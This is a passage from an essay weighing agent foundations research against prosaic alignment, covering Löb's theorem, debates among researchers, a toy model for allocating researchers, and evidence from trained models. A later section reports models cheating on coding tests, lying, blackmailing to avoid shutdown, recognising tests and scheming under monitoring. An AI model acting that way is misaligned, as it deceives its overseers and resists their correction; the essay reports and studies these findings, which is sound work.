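The first agent can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's code. The argument fails at step 2. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states Löb's theorem, which is that if a system proves that a statement is true if provable, then it proves the statement. A system that proved step 2 for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So if S is consistent, the first agent can't use S to show that S is trustworthy in general.

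An agent could instead use a stronger system, consisting of S and the assumption that S is sound. It could then trust a successor that used S alone, but that successor couldn't trust another agent like itself. An agent that started with ten such assumptions, each being that the system below it is sound, could approve ten generations of successors but no more. MIRI called the problem "tiling" because it wanted agents that could approve successors of the same kind indefinitely, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

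*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates the problem of trusting another agent's judgements in general from the easier problem of accepting one particular judgement. It suggests avoiding the general problem by letting the second agent think but not act, perhaps by limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. This makes trust easier, but it prevents a successor from doing some of what it was built to do.

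The obstacle also affects agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form certain sentences about themselves. Researchers use these logics to model agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

Neural networks, however, don't need a proof before they act, so the strict form of the obstacle doesn't apply to them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already attributed AI's recent success to a move away from logic and towards statistical learning. Much of the difficulty also seems to come from demanding certainty, since a logical inductor learns to trust its own future beliefs without paradox. But trusting one's own later beliefs about mathematics is much easier than trusting another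 machine's goals. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee but doesn't supply another, so a developer who uses one model to help train a stronger one still has to decide what evidence would justify that trust.

### Four ways the theory could help

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that people had defended and attacked this research on four different grounds, often without saying which.

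| Case | What the research would do |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Add something useful to AI safety, whether or not other research adds more |
| Deconfusion | Clear up confusions about agents that would otherwise make alignment hopeless |
| Precise specification | Provide a theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI from the ground up |
| Prediction | Provide a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do, however people built it |

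The easiest case to defend is that the research is incidentally useful. Wei Dai argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems could fail by making decisions badly. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to choose the research over other work. The case also fails if the research speeds up capabilities more than it helps safety. Dai gave this worry as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

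The deconfusion argument for agent foundations doesn't need a precise theory. Its weakest step is the claim that alignment is hopeless without this research, since work on machine learning or human psychology might clear up the same confusions. The best evidence for the argument is probably the idea that a trained system could end up with different goals from the ones its developers trained it to pursue. Demski and Garrabrant called this problem subsystem alignment, and researchers now look for it in language models. The example shows that clearer concepts can be useful long before anyone has a finished theory. It is much weaker evidence for the value of logical induction or decision theory, because people can understand the idea with hardly any mathematics.

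Precise specification requires that an exact theory of good reasoning exists and that someone uses it to build AI. Christiano doubted that such a theory exists, and Dewey doubted that it would help with real systems. The rise of neural networks has made it harder to build AI from such a theory.

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, distinguished between reasoning that a system's designers understand and reasoning that emerges inside a part they don't understand. AlphaGo's designers understood how it searched through moves and how it learned by playing against itself, but not how its network judged a position. MIRI expected that ordinary AI development would eventually produce systems whose most powerful planning happened in the part nobody understood, and that this planning would serve a more or less random goal. It hoped to find a theory of good reasoning in time for people to build systems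 that did this planning in parts they understood. Soares said he would have been less worried if nobody could build a very capable system without such a theory.

MIRI was right that an AI system's reasoning would end up in the parts set by training. A language model's abilities come from billions of numbers set this way, and its developers understand the training procedure far better than the result. This also makes MIRI's remedy hard to apply, because a theory of how to design a transparent reasoner doesn't help much with a reasoner produced by training, unless developers are willing to start again.

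The prediction case is therefore the one that matters most for neural networks. It is also the most ambitious, because it requires a theory that works for all AI systems, whereas a theory for precise specification has to work for at least one. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had made the prediction case, although critics sometimes assumed that MIRI had. Wentworth, who worked elsewhere, said prediction was his goal. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and large numbers of particles. In principle, physicists could calculate all its results from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict very little without it.

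Kosoy thought prediction was too ambitious, because no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. A theory would have to assume something about how people had built the system. She suggested more modest ways for theory to guide practice, and compared one of them to Q-learning, a method by which a program learns how good each action is in each situation. The original version keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action, and mathematicians have proved that under suitable conditions the entries become correct. The table is far too large for most real problems, so engineers replaced it with a neural network. The proof no longer applied, but the method worked well enough to play Atari games. Alignment researchers could likewise build a fast imitation of a method that is provably safe but too slow to run. This resembles the earlier suggestion for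 combining MIRI's work with Christiano's.

The most plausible way for a theory of ideal agents to help with neural networks is for a theorist to find the ideal method and an engineer to show that the network stays close enough to it. The second task may be harder, since a network could match the ideal method in every test and still depart from it when the stakes were high.

### Whether rationality is like momentum

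In 2018 Ngo was sceptical of agent foundations because he doubted a mindset behind it, which he called "realism about rationality". He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought that people drawn to agent foundations expected intelligence to be like momentum, while he expected it to be more like fitness.

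Ngo wrote that such people found it natural to believe, for example, that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even if they cause no obvious harm. A friend had told him that if someone made his mind much larger, a contradiction in his values would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might still be an odd collection of parts, as human minds are, and that "beliefs" might describe it only loosely. Neural networks, the closest thing to human intelligence that anyone had built, were messy too.

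Demski answered that his work didn't depend on the mindset. He also thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but pointed out that biologists still needed the theory of evolution. He compared the critics to people telling biologists they could manage without that theory.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it mattered a great deal how exact the theory was. Someone writing a search engine can ignore the circuits underneath because they do almost exactly what they are supposed to do. A vaguer theory can support conclusions about what it directly describes, but not about things built several layers above it. Shah thought MIRI's theories would have to influence machine learning, which would then have to influence advanced AI, and that they would never be exact enough for their conclusions to survive both steps. For example, a conclusion with an 80% chance of surviving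 each of three steps has only a 51% chance of surviving all three.

He also drew a comparison with medicine, arguing that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work learns more by studying animals that have taken them than by developing a general theory of what makes animals fit. Likewise, research on the safety of existing machine-learning systems can be vague and still useful, because it is already about the systems researchers want to understand.

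Daniel Filan, who was more sympathetic to an exact theory, replied that layers don't have to be perfect. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because engineers have allowed for a certain number of failures. A theory of rationality could support further layers in the same way if it came with reliable estimates of its errors. Shah agreed in principle but doubted that anyone would find useful estimates. Theories of how deep learning generalizes to new data didn't provide them, except in special cases that had little to do with its main successes.

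Demski suggested a different way to become confident that a system is safe, modelled on computer security. Security experts look for a safety argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, instead of trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually built. This is a serious problem for agent foundations, because the theory's assumptions are about idealised agents and somebody has to show that they hold for a particular network.

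Demski and Shah disagreed less than this suggests, since both were pessimistic that a theory would arrive in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on one anyway because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it. Shah conceded that an inexact theory is more valuable when people have to get something right the first time. For example, biologists could have discovered from experience alone that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but more patients would have died. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI developers would get the chance to learn from their mistakes, a question that theorems about agents can't settle.

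Ngo later narrowed his objection. He accepted that people might come to understand what intelligence is, as they had come to understand fitness, but he doubted that they would do so by studying perfect intelligence. He argued that fitness is a useful idea even though "perfect fitness" makes little sense, and that perfect rationality might not make sense either. Demski replied that logical induction was meant to get away from perfection, because it dealt with reasoners who have limited time. He described the programme as starting with ideal rationality and trying "to drag it down to Earth". Ngo thought this wouldn't get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski pointed out that probability theory had started as a simplified account of gambling and had become extremely useful.

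Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. In 2026 he argued that hardly anyone before Newton, Darwin or Turing would have believed that theories as simple as theirs could explain so much. A subject that is really messy looks the same from the outside as one that nobody understands yet, and he thinks betting that a subject is messy has gone badly in many fields.

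This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that there is one. A list of great theories leaves out the subjects in which people looked for one and failed, and Ngo acknowledged that there are such subjects. Nobody has found a theory of intelligence, but that is weak evidence against one because so few people have looked. Far more effort has gone into making deep learning work.

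### Rockets, steam engines and birds

Yudkowsky made his best-known case for the research in 2018, when he compared trying to align advanced AI without understanding agents to trying to reach the Moon without calculus or Newton's physics. In his analogy, theorists study how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round planet with no air. Practical people object that real rockets aren't cannonballs. The theorists reply that nobody yet knows where to aim even in this simple case, so nobody should expect to succeed with a real rocket.

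The analogy explains why MIRI studied problems that no real machine would face. Newcomb's problem and the choice between $5 and $10 are like the cannonball, simple cases that a good theory should handle. The analogy also assumes that intelligence has laws as exact as those of gravity, which the critics deny. Newton's equations describe a real rocket very closely, and engineers can measure and add what they leave out, such as air drag, but no comparable equation describes a neural network's plans.

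Engineers were building steam engines more than a century before scientists developed thermodynamics, and the scientists needed working engines to measure. Science also helped engineering, since James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about how materials absorb heat. But Black made those discoveries by experiment, not from a theory of ideal engines. This precedent favours studying existing networks carefully while developing theory alongside.

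One of MIRI's defenders compared building AI to building aeroplanes. A complete account of how birds fly would be very complicated, but engineers didn't need one to build aeroplanes, which are simpler than birds and carry much more. People might likewise build an AI that is easier to understand than a brain. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence has to be messy, but it applies to AI that people design, and a trained network is more like a bird in that nobody designed its inner workings.

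Another argument for messiness comes from computer science, where better methods are often more complicated. The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is harder to describe, and one that takes about n^2.4 is much harder. If intelligence works this way, more capable systems will look less like a simple ideal.

Kosoy didn't think a general theory had to describe every detail. She compared it to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theory seldom gives a programmer the best method, but it can show that a fast method is impossible, or that a problem is hard enough to use for encryption. Engineers still have to write the program and check that it fits the theory's assumptions. On this view, agent foundations could show what sort of safety guarantee is possible, even if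 it never predicted what a particular network would do.

### Evidence from trained systems

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The theorem applies to any such agent, including a trained network.

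For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door some unknown fraction of the time. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice flips when k is about 30, it must be acting as if the door opens about 30% of the time. The more reliable the agent is and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model has to be. Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need such a model.

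This is the kind of result the prediction case calls for, because it starts from what an agent can do and assumes nothing about how the agent was built. It also partly answers Dovetail's question about whether things that behave like agents must have an agent's parts inside them. But it assumes a fairly simple environment that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't show where in a network the model is. Nor does it show what the agent wants, since a dangerous agent and a helpful one could have the same model of the world.

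Other researchers have tested whether language models behave as theories of rational choice suggest. In late 2024 Oesterheld and a different group of co-authors published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Decision theorists all agree on the answers to some of the questions but disagree on others. The models that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box, even though many philosophers defend causal decision theory. But the models had learned from what people have written about such problems, and their answers may not match how they would act when another AI system was predicting them.

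In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value explained larger models' choices better than smaller models'. An agent foundations researcher might expect this, since an ideal agent has consistent preferences. The result counts against the idea that more capable systems must be less coherent, at least in this respect. However, making a model pick one of two options may make its preferences look more settled than they are, and consistent survey answers don't show that a model pursues those preferences on long tasks.

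None of these studies depended on logical induction or a solution to the Löbian obstacle. They suggest, though, that the programme's basic questions, about what agents must know and how they choose, make sense for trained systems. In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's history, one participant who was otherwise sympathetic to work on existing models listed the theories that seemed most real to her, including the mathematics of how networks learn, the study of how they represent what they predict, and causal accounts of what an agent is. She thought none of them was ready for developers to use. Ngo counted some of this research as agent foundations, so people who agree that the work is promising can still disagree about which programme should get credit for it.

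The most sceptical view in that discussion came from an early contributor to the field, who had supplied the main idea behind the 2014 paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. The contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems that companies are now building, and described the field as "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor loved the work, left others to decide whether it deserved funding, and disliked hearing anyone oversell it.

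## Whether moving people and money away was the right choice

The best division of researchers depends on each approach's chance of working, how much each extra person adds, and how much time is left. Someone can therefore think that a theory of agents would apply to neural networks and still want few people working on it, because other research looks more promising. But because so few people are trying, even someone who doubts that the theory applies can want more people on it.

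### Why a low chance of success can justify a small share

Suppose 600 researchers can work on either theory or experiments. Theory has a 10% chance of being able to solve the problem, and experiments have a 50% chance. In either, quadrupling the number of people doubles what they achieve, so the value of each is its chance of working multiplied by the square root of the number of people in it. If everyone does experiments, the total value is 0.5 × √600 = 12.25. If 23 people move to theory, the total rises to 0.5 × √577 + 0.1 × √23 = 12.49.

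| People on theory | People on experiments | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 12.25 |
| 8 | 592 | 12.45 |
| 23 | 577 | 12.49 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.18 |

With these numbers, the best choice is 23 theorists, or about 4% of the field. The first eight provide most of the gain, and a hundred would be worse than none. A low chance of success makes the best share small but not zero, because the first person in a neglected line of research adds more than the 600th person in a crowded one. (This assumes that one or two people can achieve something alone. If theory needs a team of ten before it gets anywhere, having no theorists may be better than having five.)

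Theory's best share is much larger if returns diminish faster. If each doubling of the number of people adds the same amount, the best split matches the ratio of the chances, 10 to 50, so theory gets 100 of the 600 researchers.

Time matters because an unfinished theory may be useless. Suppose a finished theory has a 20% chance of solving the problem, and theorists have a 50% chance of finishing it within 20 years, 25% within 10 and 5% within 3. The chance that experiments can work stays at 50%.

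| Years left | Chance that theory finishes and works | Best number of theorists if four times the people achieve twice as much | Best number if each doubling adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 23 | 100 |
| 10 | 5% | 6 | 55 |
| 3 | 1% | fewer than 1 | 12 |

Nobody knows how many years are left, so a planner has to average over the possibilities. If 3 years and 20 years are equally likely, theory has a 5.5% chance. The best number of theorists is then 7 on the first assumption and 59 on the second, so the eight people in agent foundations organisations in 2025 could be about right or far too few. These chances are invented, but most real arguments about the decline are reasons to raise or lower one of them.

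### Feedback from real systems

A machine-learning researcher may learn within weeks that an idea has failed, while a theorist can spend years on mathematics that turns out to be useless. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this argument even against Christiano's later mathematical work. The essay predicts that people will learn to align deep learning systems through trial and error, since nearly all progress in deep learning has come that way.

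Wentworth gave the best-known answer in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), which compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He explains this partly by selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the sensors people rely on. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and produces some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but they can hardly measure whether it will matter. Repeated across a field, this leaves most people working on easy problems.

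Wentworth admits that the easy problems could still be the right ones, so Bob's research may be useful. The story shows only that the popularity of Bob's kind of research is weak evidence of its usefulness, and that Alice's departure is weak evidence that her problem was unimportant.

He also thinks people flinch away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a system able to tamper with its sensors could hide any problem from its operators. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. One reader doubted that this happens, since people who point out new difficulties tend to win respect. Another said that researchers had openly admitted to it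 five years earlier.

Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blamed the field's habits largely on recruitment through student clubs, which was at least partly wrong. Someone familiar with the MATS training programme replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its recent scholars, and that about half of the people it accepted already had jobs. But another reader pointed out that BlueDot's introductory course, which people usually recommended to newcomers, had dropped its agent foundations module.

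One reader who replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* judged theory more harshly, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The reader thought the community's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models, and complained that theorists sometimes assumed unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. Another reader answered that machine-learning theorists make both assumptions too, and that it was agent foundations researchers who were trying to do without the boundary. This is a fair description of research on embedded agency, but it doesn't show that the research succeeded in removing the assumption.

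Leo Gao raised a more moderate objection, accepting that much alignment research was poor but saying this was true of many fields that still made progress. Some researchers had long dismissed neural networks as shallow imitations of real understanding, and had turned out to be largely wrong. Wentworth replied that the amount of bad work worried him less than the fact that bad work attracted people most successfully. Gao pointed out that the same had been true of AI research in general, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how models improve with scale.

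Gao's example partly supports Wentworth. Scaling succeeded because a few people kept working on an idea that most of their colleagues thought uninteresting. That is a reason to keep a few people on unfashionable ideas, but it doesn't show which ones.

Theorists can also stay too long with a problem. One critic guessed that persisting with doomed approaches had done as much harm as searching for easy problems, and thought decision theory should probably not take up about 30% of the effort. The critic also said that theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong. In a later review of Wentworth's essay, a critic who still disagreed with it wrote that much of what Wentworth had called searching under the streetlight was "correct prioritization by tractability".

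Tractability matters. In the example, it is part of the chance that research will succeed, and a researcher who sees no way to start should usually do something else. But a funder who counts only visible results will give too little to any problem whose first years produce none. One of Wentworth's readers observed that Einstein took roughly ten years to get from his first ideas to a main result. Another replied that this makes it hard to decide whom to fund, and had no solution.

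### Short deadlines and early starts

MIRI closed its agent foundations team because it thought the work would not finish in time. But slow work has to start early, and a field that waits for a crisis before funding theory will get the theory too late. If a theory of agents takes 20 years of work in which each step depends on the last, starting in 2026 instead of 2015 would delay the finish from 2035 to 2046.

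This works better as a criticism of decisions made around 2017 than as an argument for hiring theorists now. It also partly conflicts with Soares's belief that deconfusion is largely serial, because if so, the field lost little when newcomers went elsewhere. The loss was greater if theorists needed to try many directions to find one that worked, because separate groups can do that at the same time.

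Short deadlines also make the alternatives less likely to succeed. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth said that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. If having only three years left cut the chance that experiments work from 50% to 25%, the best number of theorists under the first assumption about returns would rise only from a quarter of a person to one.

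The value of agent foundations therefore depends mostly on the chance that there is more time than people fear. AI progress could slow, or governments could agree to the halt that MIRI wants. Current methods might also keep roughly human-level systems under control for some years, giving theorists time to prepare for much more capable ones. Someone certain that none of this will happen has good reason to work on something else, but few people should be that certain.

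### What well-behaved models show

By early 2026 some researchers thought alignment was proving easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

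Garriga-Alonso thinks models learn a good deal about human values from the human writing in their training data. This helps with the smiling-dolls problem in MIRI's 2014 agenda, though a system that understands what people want may still not pursue it. He also argues that progress has been gradual enough for developers to learn from many failures.

Leike, who by then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave more detailed evidence in a January 2026 essay. Despite its title, *Alignment is not solved* argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Leike had been nervous in early 2025, as companies began using much more reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, which he thinks "didn't age well".

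The models improved over the following months. Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits. One AI system tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. A second system judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

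A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that one set of training data made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The model then recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test recognition explains little of the improvement. He was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. Some extra examples, practice tasks and artificial training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, in which a model acting on its own works against people.

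If simple remedies keep working, the estimated chance that experiments succeed should be higher than 50%, and the best share for theory falls. But Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models do and use this to write training data and check results. He expects many current methods to stop working as they do now when models act in ways that people can't follow, and he calls alignment at that stage an unsolved problem.

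Other researchers who study current systems also question whether today's methods will work on systems much smarter than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person would want after ideal reflection, it would be a close call. But he told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet tested current methods on it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Soares had made a similar argument about research plans in general. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas, but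 its good behaviour will not.

Despite these limits, the good results are still some evidence. Language models became very capable without single-mindedly pursuing a goal, which many people worried about AI before 2020 had not expected. Anyone who valued agent foundations mainly because they expected AI to pursue goals that way should value it somewhat less now. But developers keep correcting the misbehaviour they can see, so their models would look better over time even if hidden problems remained. After a series of autonomous hacking incidents in 2026, Ngo thought it bizarre to call technical safety surprisingly good. A more optimistic participant in the same discussion agreed that the incidents revealed a problem with current models.

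*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls for ways to turn more computing power into more honest and obedient models, and rejects the idea that alignment is missing "one clever idea". Finding these ways will take many rounds of experiments. Aviation became safe largely through this kind of patient work. But the essay also credits recent progress partly to models not scheming or colluding much, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. It warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring alignment would be hard. The case for theory would then be stronger, since experiments would give less reliable feedback.

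Leike hopes that people won't have to align superintelligence themselves, and will only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He thinks this is close, because Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. It is weak at what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where nobody can easily score the answer. His team worked on these for much of 2025 but made little progress.

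A different objection, from a reader of Leike's essay, is that many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, while human scientists make different ones and so can correct one another. The copies' judgement also affects small decisions throughout a project, such as which results to plot, so nobody can check it in one place. This is a reason to keep some people who understand the problem independently of the models. Agent foundations is one of the few areas that still train such people, although the objection doesn't show that agent foundations is the answer.

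### Whether prosaic alignment sped up AI

Ngo has a different complaint, that prosaic alignment brought dangerous AI closer. In *What just happened?*, he traces ChatGPT to work that researchers had justified as alignment. One source was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback to give answers people rated highly. The other was WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined that project, partly on the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

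Ngo gives a similar account of DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model and then led a project to train one on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that the company had to build the assistant before there was anything to align.

Christiano has defended the work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's comparison, in which people preferred answers from a small model trained on feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained on examples. This is good evidence that training on feedback made models more useful, though it can't show how the public would have reacted to a slightly worse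 chatbot.

Christiano also argues that delay can be dangerous. If researchers leave easy improvements unmade, people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be more sudden when someone makes them. He would rather have the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that already spends a lot can't suddenly spend ten times more. Ngo thinks the simplest assumption is that people get further if they start earlier. He also noticed that alignment researchers used arguments like Christiano's to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Eventually there was little left to limit it except the supply of chips, and AI companies were spending enormous sums on that too.

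If Ngo is right, prosaic alignment harmed agent foundations both by drawing people away and by leaving it less time. In the example above, cutting the time left from 20 years to 10 halves the chance that theory succeeds. Ngo complains that a community which meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, though he does not claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world.

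Some of Ngo's readers doubted that anyone had made an avoidable mistake. One suggested that improving capabilities was easier than improving alignment, and that anyone who warned the world about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. Others argued that the right comparison is with a world where nobody had worked publicly on alignment, in which people might have built equally powerful AI with less safety research. MIRI was also partly to blame by Ngo's standard, since he records that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm was an early backer of DeepMind.

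Ngo's preference for agent foundations depends on the claim that the research does little harm if it fails. Wei Dai offered MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI as a counterexample. Ngo doubted that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, but Dai knew of no clear retraction until much later. Dai also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. This report is second-hand, but it is consistent with MIRI's later attempt to replace gradient descent.

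The theory might also be dangerous if it succeeded, because a real understanding of intelligence could speed up capabilities more than anything prosaic researchers did. This worry helped persuade MIRI to keep most of its results private. One reader suggested that the mathematics of rational choice had already helped people develop reinforcement learning by giving a clear idea of reward. Ngo conceded that he still had to explain why conceptual progress would help alignment more than capabilities.

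Prosaic alignment has so far contributed to widely used products, while hardly anyone building AI uses logical induction. Ngo is right that failed theory does little harm, but funders pay for theory because they hope it will succeed.

### What people concluded from MIRI's defeat

In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a theorist whom MIRI had supported wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI's despair gave people another reason to work on something else. If MIRI was right, nothing would help, so they might as well assume that it was wrong.

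The theorist thought that any serious approach to alignment had to pursue the broad goals of agent foundations, but that MIRI had done so badly, listening too much to its founders and to itself, paying too little attention to earlier research, and organising its work poorly. The theorist wanted a separate community that combined mathematics with experiments designed to test it, with its own conferences, training and academic laboratories.

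MIRI's failure is only weak evidence against agent foundations if a small institute would probably have failed even with a workable approach. Suppose someone gave agent foundations a 10% chance of being workable and, if it was, gave a small institute a 20% chance of succeeding within ten years. After the institute fails, their estimate should fall from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. It would fall to about 2% only if the institute's chance of success had been 80%, which is hard to believe of about ten people working on a problem that MIRI itself considered extremely hard.

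MIRI's main failure by 2020 was also in its newer research directions, not in embedded agency. The 2024 decision is stronger evidence that moving away was right, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the agent foundations team's work well and no longer had enough hope for it. But by then they were pessimistic about nearly all alignment research. Someone who accepts their judgement of agent foundations but ignores their judgement of prosaic alignment needs a reason to treat the two differently.

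### AI that proves theorems

AI systems can now prove major theorems, which could make theory much faster and cheaper. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) describes an early step, in which an AI system wrote a research paper in arithmetic geometry without human help. Its developers also ran it on 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and it resolved four. AI systems have since proved much harder results. They help with ordinary work too. According to *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a mathematician can describe an argument roughly and get back a precise statement with its proof. AI systems can also supply standard arguments from fields the mathematician has never studied.

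This helps most where theorists already have good definitions. For example, CORAL's small team could now prove far more about infra-Bayesian agents than it could in 2024. A small field with few mathematicians gains more from such help than a large one.

But other parts of the work may take more time than finding proofs. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls a theorem that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it, and that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, expects the difficulty to move from solving problems to writing up the answers so that people can understand them. She cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who divides the work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it.

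The kind of work that Bessis found hard makes up a particularly large share of agent foundations. Garrabrant and his colleagues had to think of the logical induction criterion before they could prove that an algorithm meets it. Nobody has yet found the right definitions for the choice between $5 and $10, so there is no agreed theorem for an AI system to prove.

The time saved depends on how much of the work is proof. If proofs take 30% of a theorist's time and AI reduces that to nothing, a 20-year programme would take 14 years. If proofs take 80%, it would take 4 years. In the example, that could determine whether the theory arrives in time. But the same AI systems also speed up capabilities research, so the time left may shrink.

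Quick proofs can also help theorists choose definitions. A theorist could propose fifty ways to define the consequences of an action not taken, and have an AI system search each one for a paradox like the one where a program's own reasoning leads it to take the $5. Theorists would get some of the rapid feedback that their critics say they lack. Leike suggests a similar approach to research in general, letting models try many things and filtering the results afterwards.

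Such a filter removes definitions that contradict themselves or lead to absurd choices, but it can't show whether a definition describes the right thing. An AI system might prove that an agent is safe in some precise sense, and a proof checker could confirm every step, but someone would still have to judge whether that sense of "safe" covers what people care about. Leike's team made little progress on fuzzy tasks of this kind, and a mistake in that judgment could lead people to trust an unsafe agent because of a correct proof.
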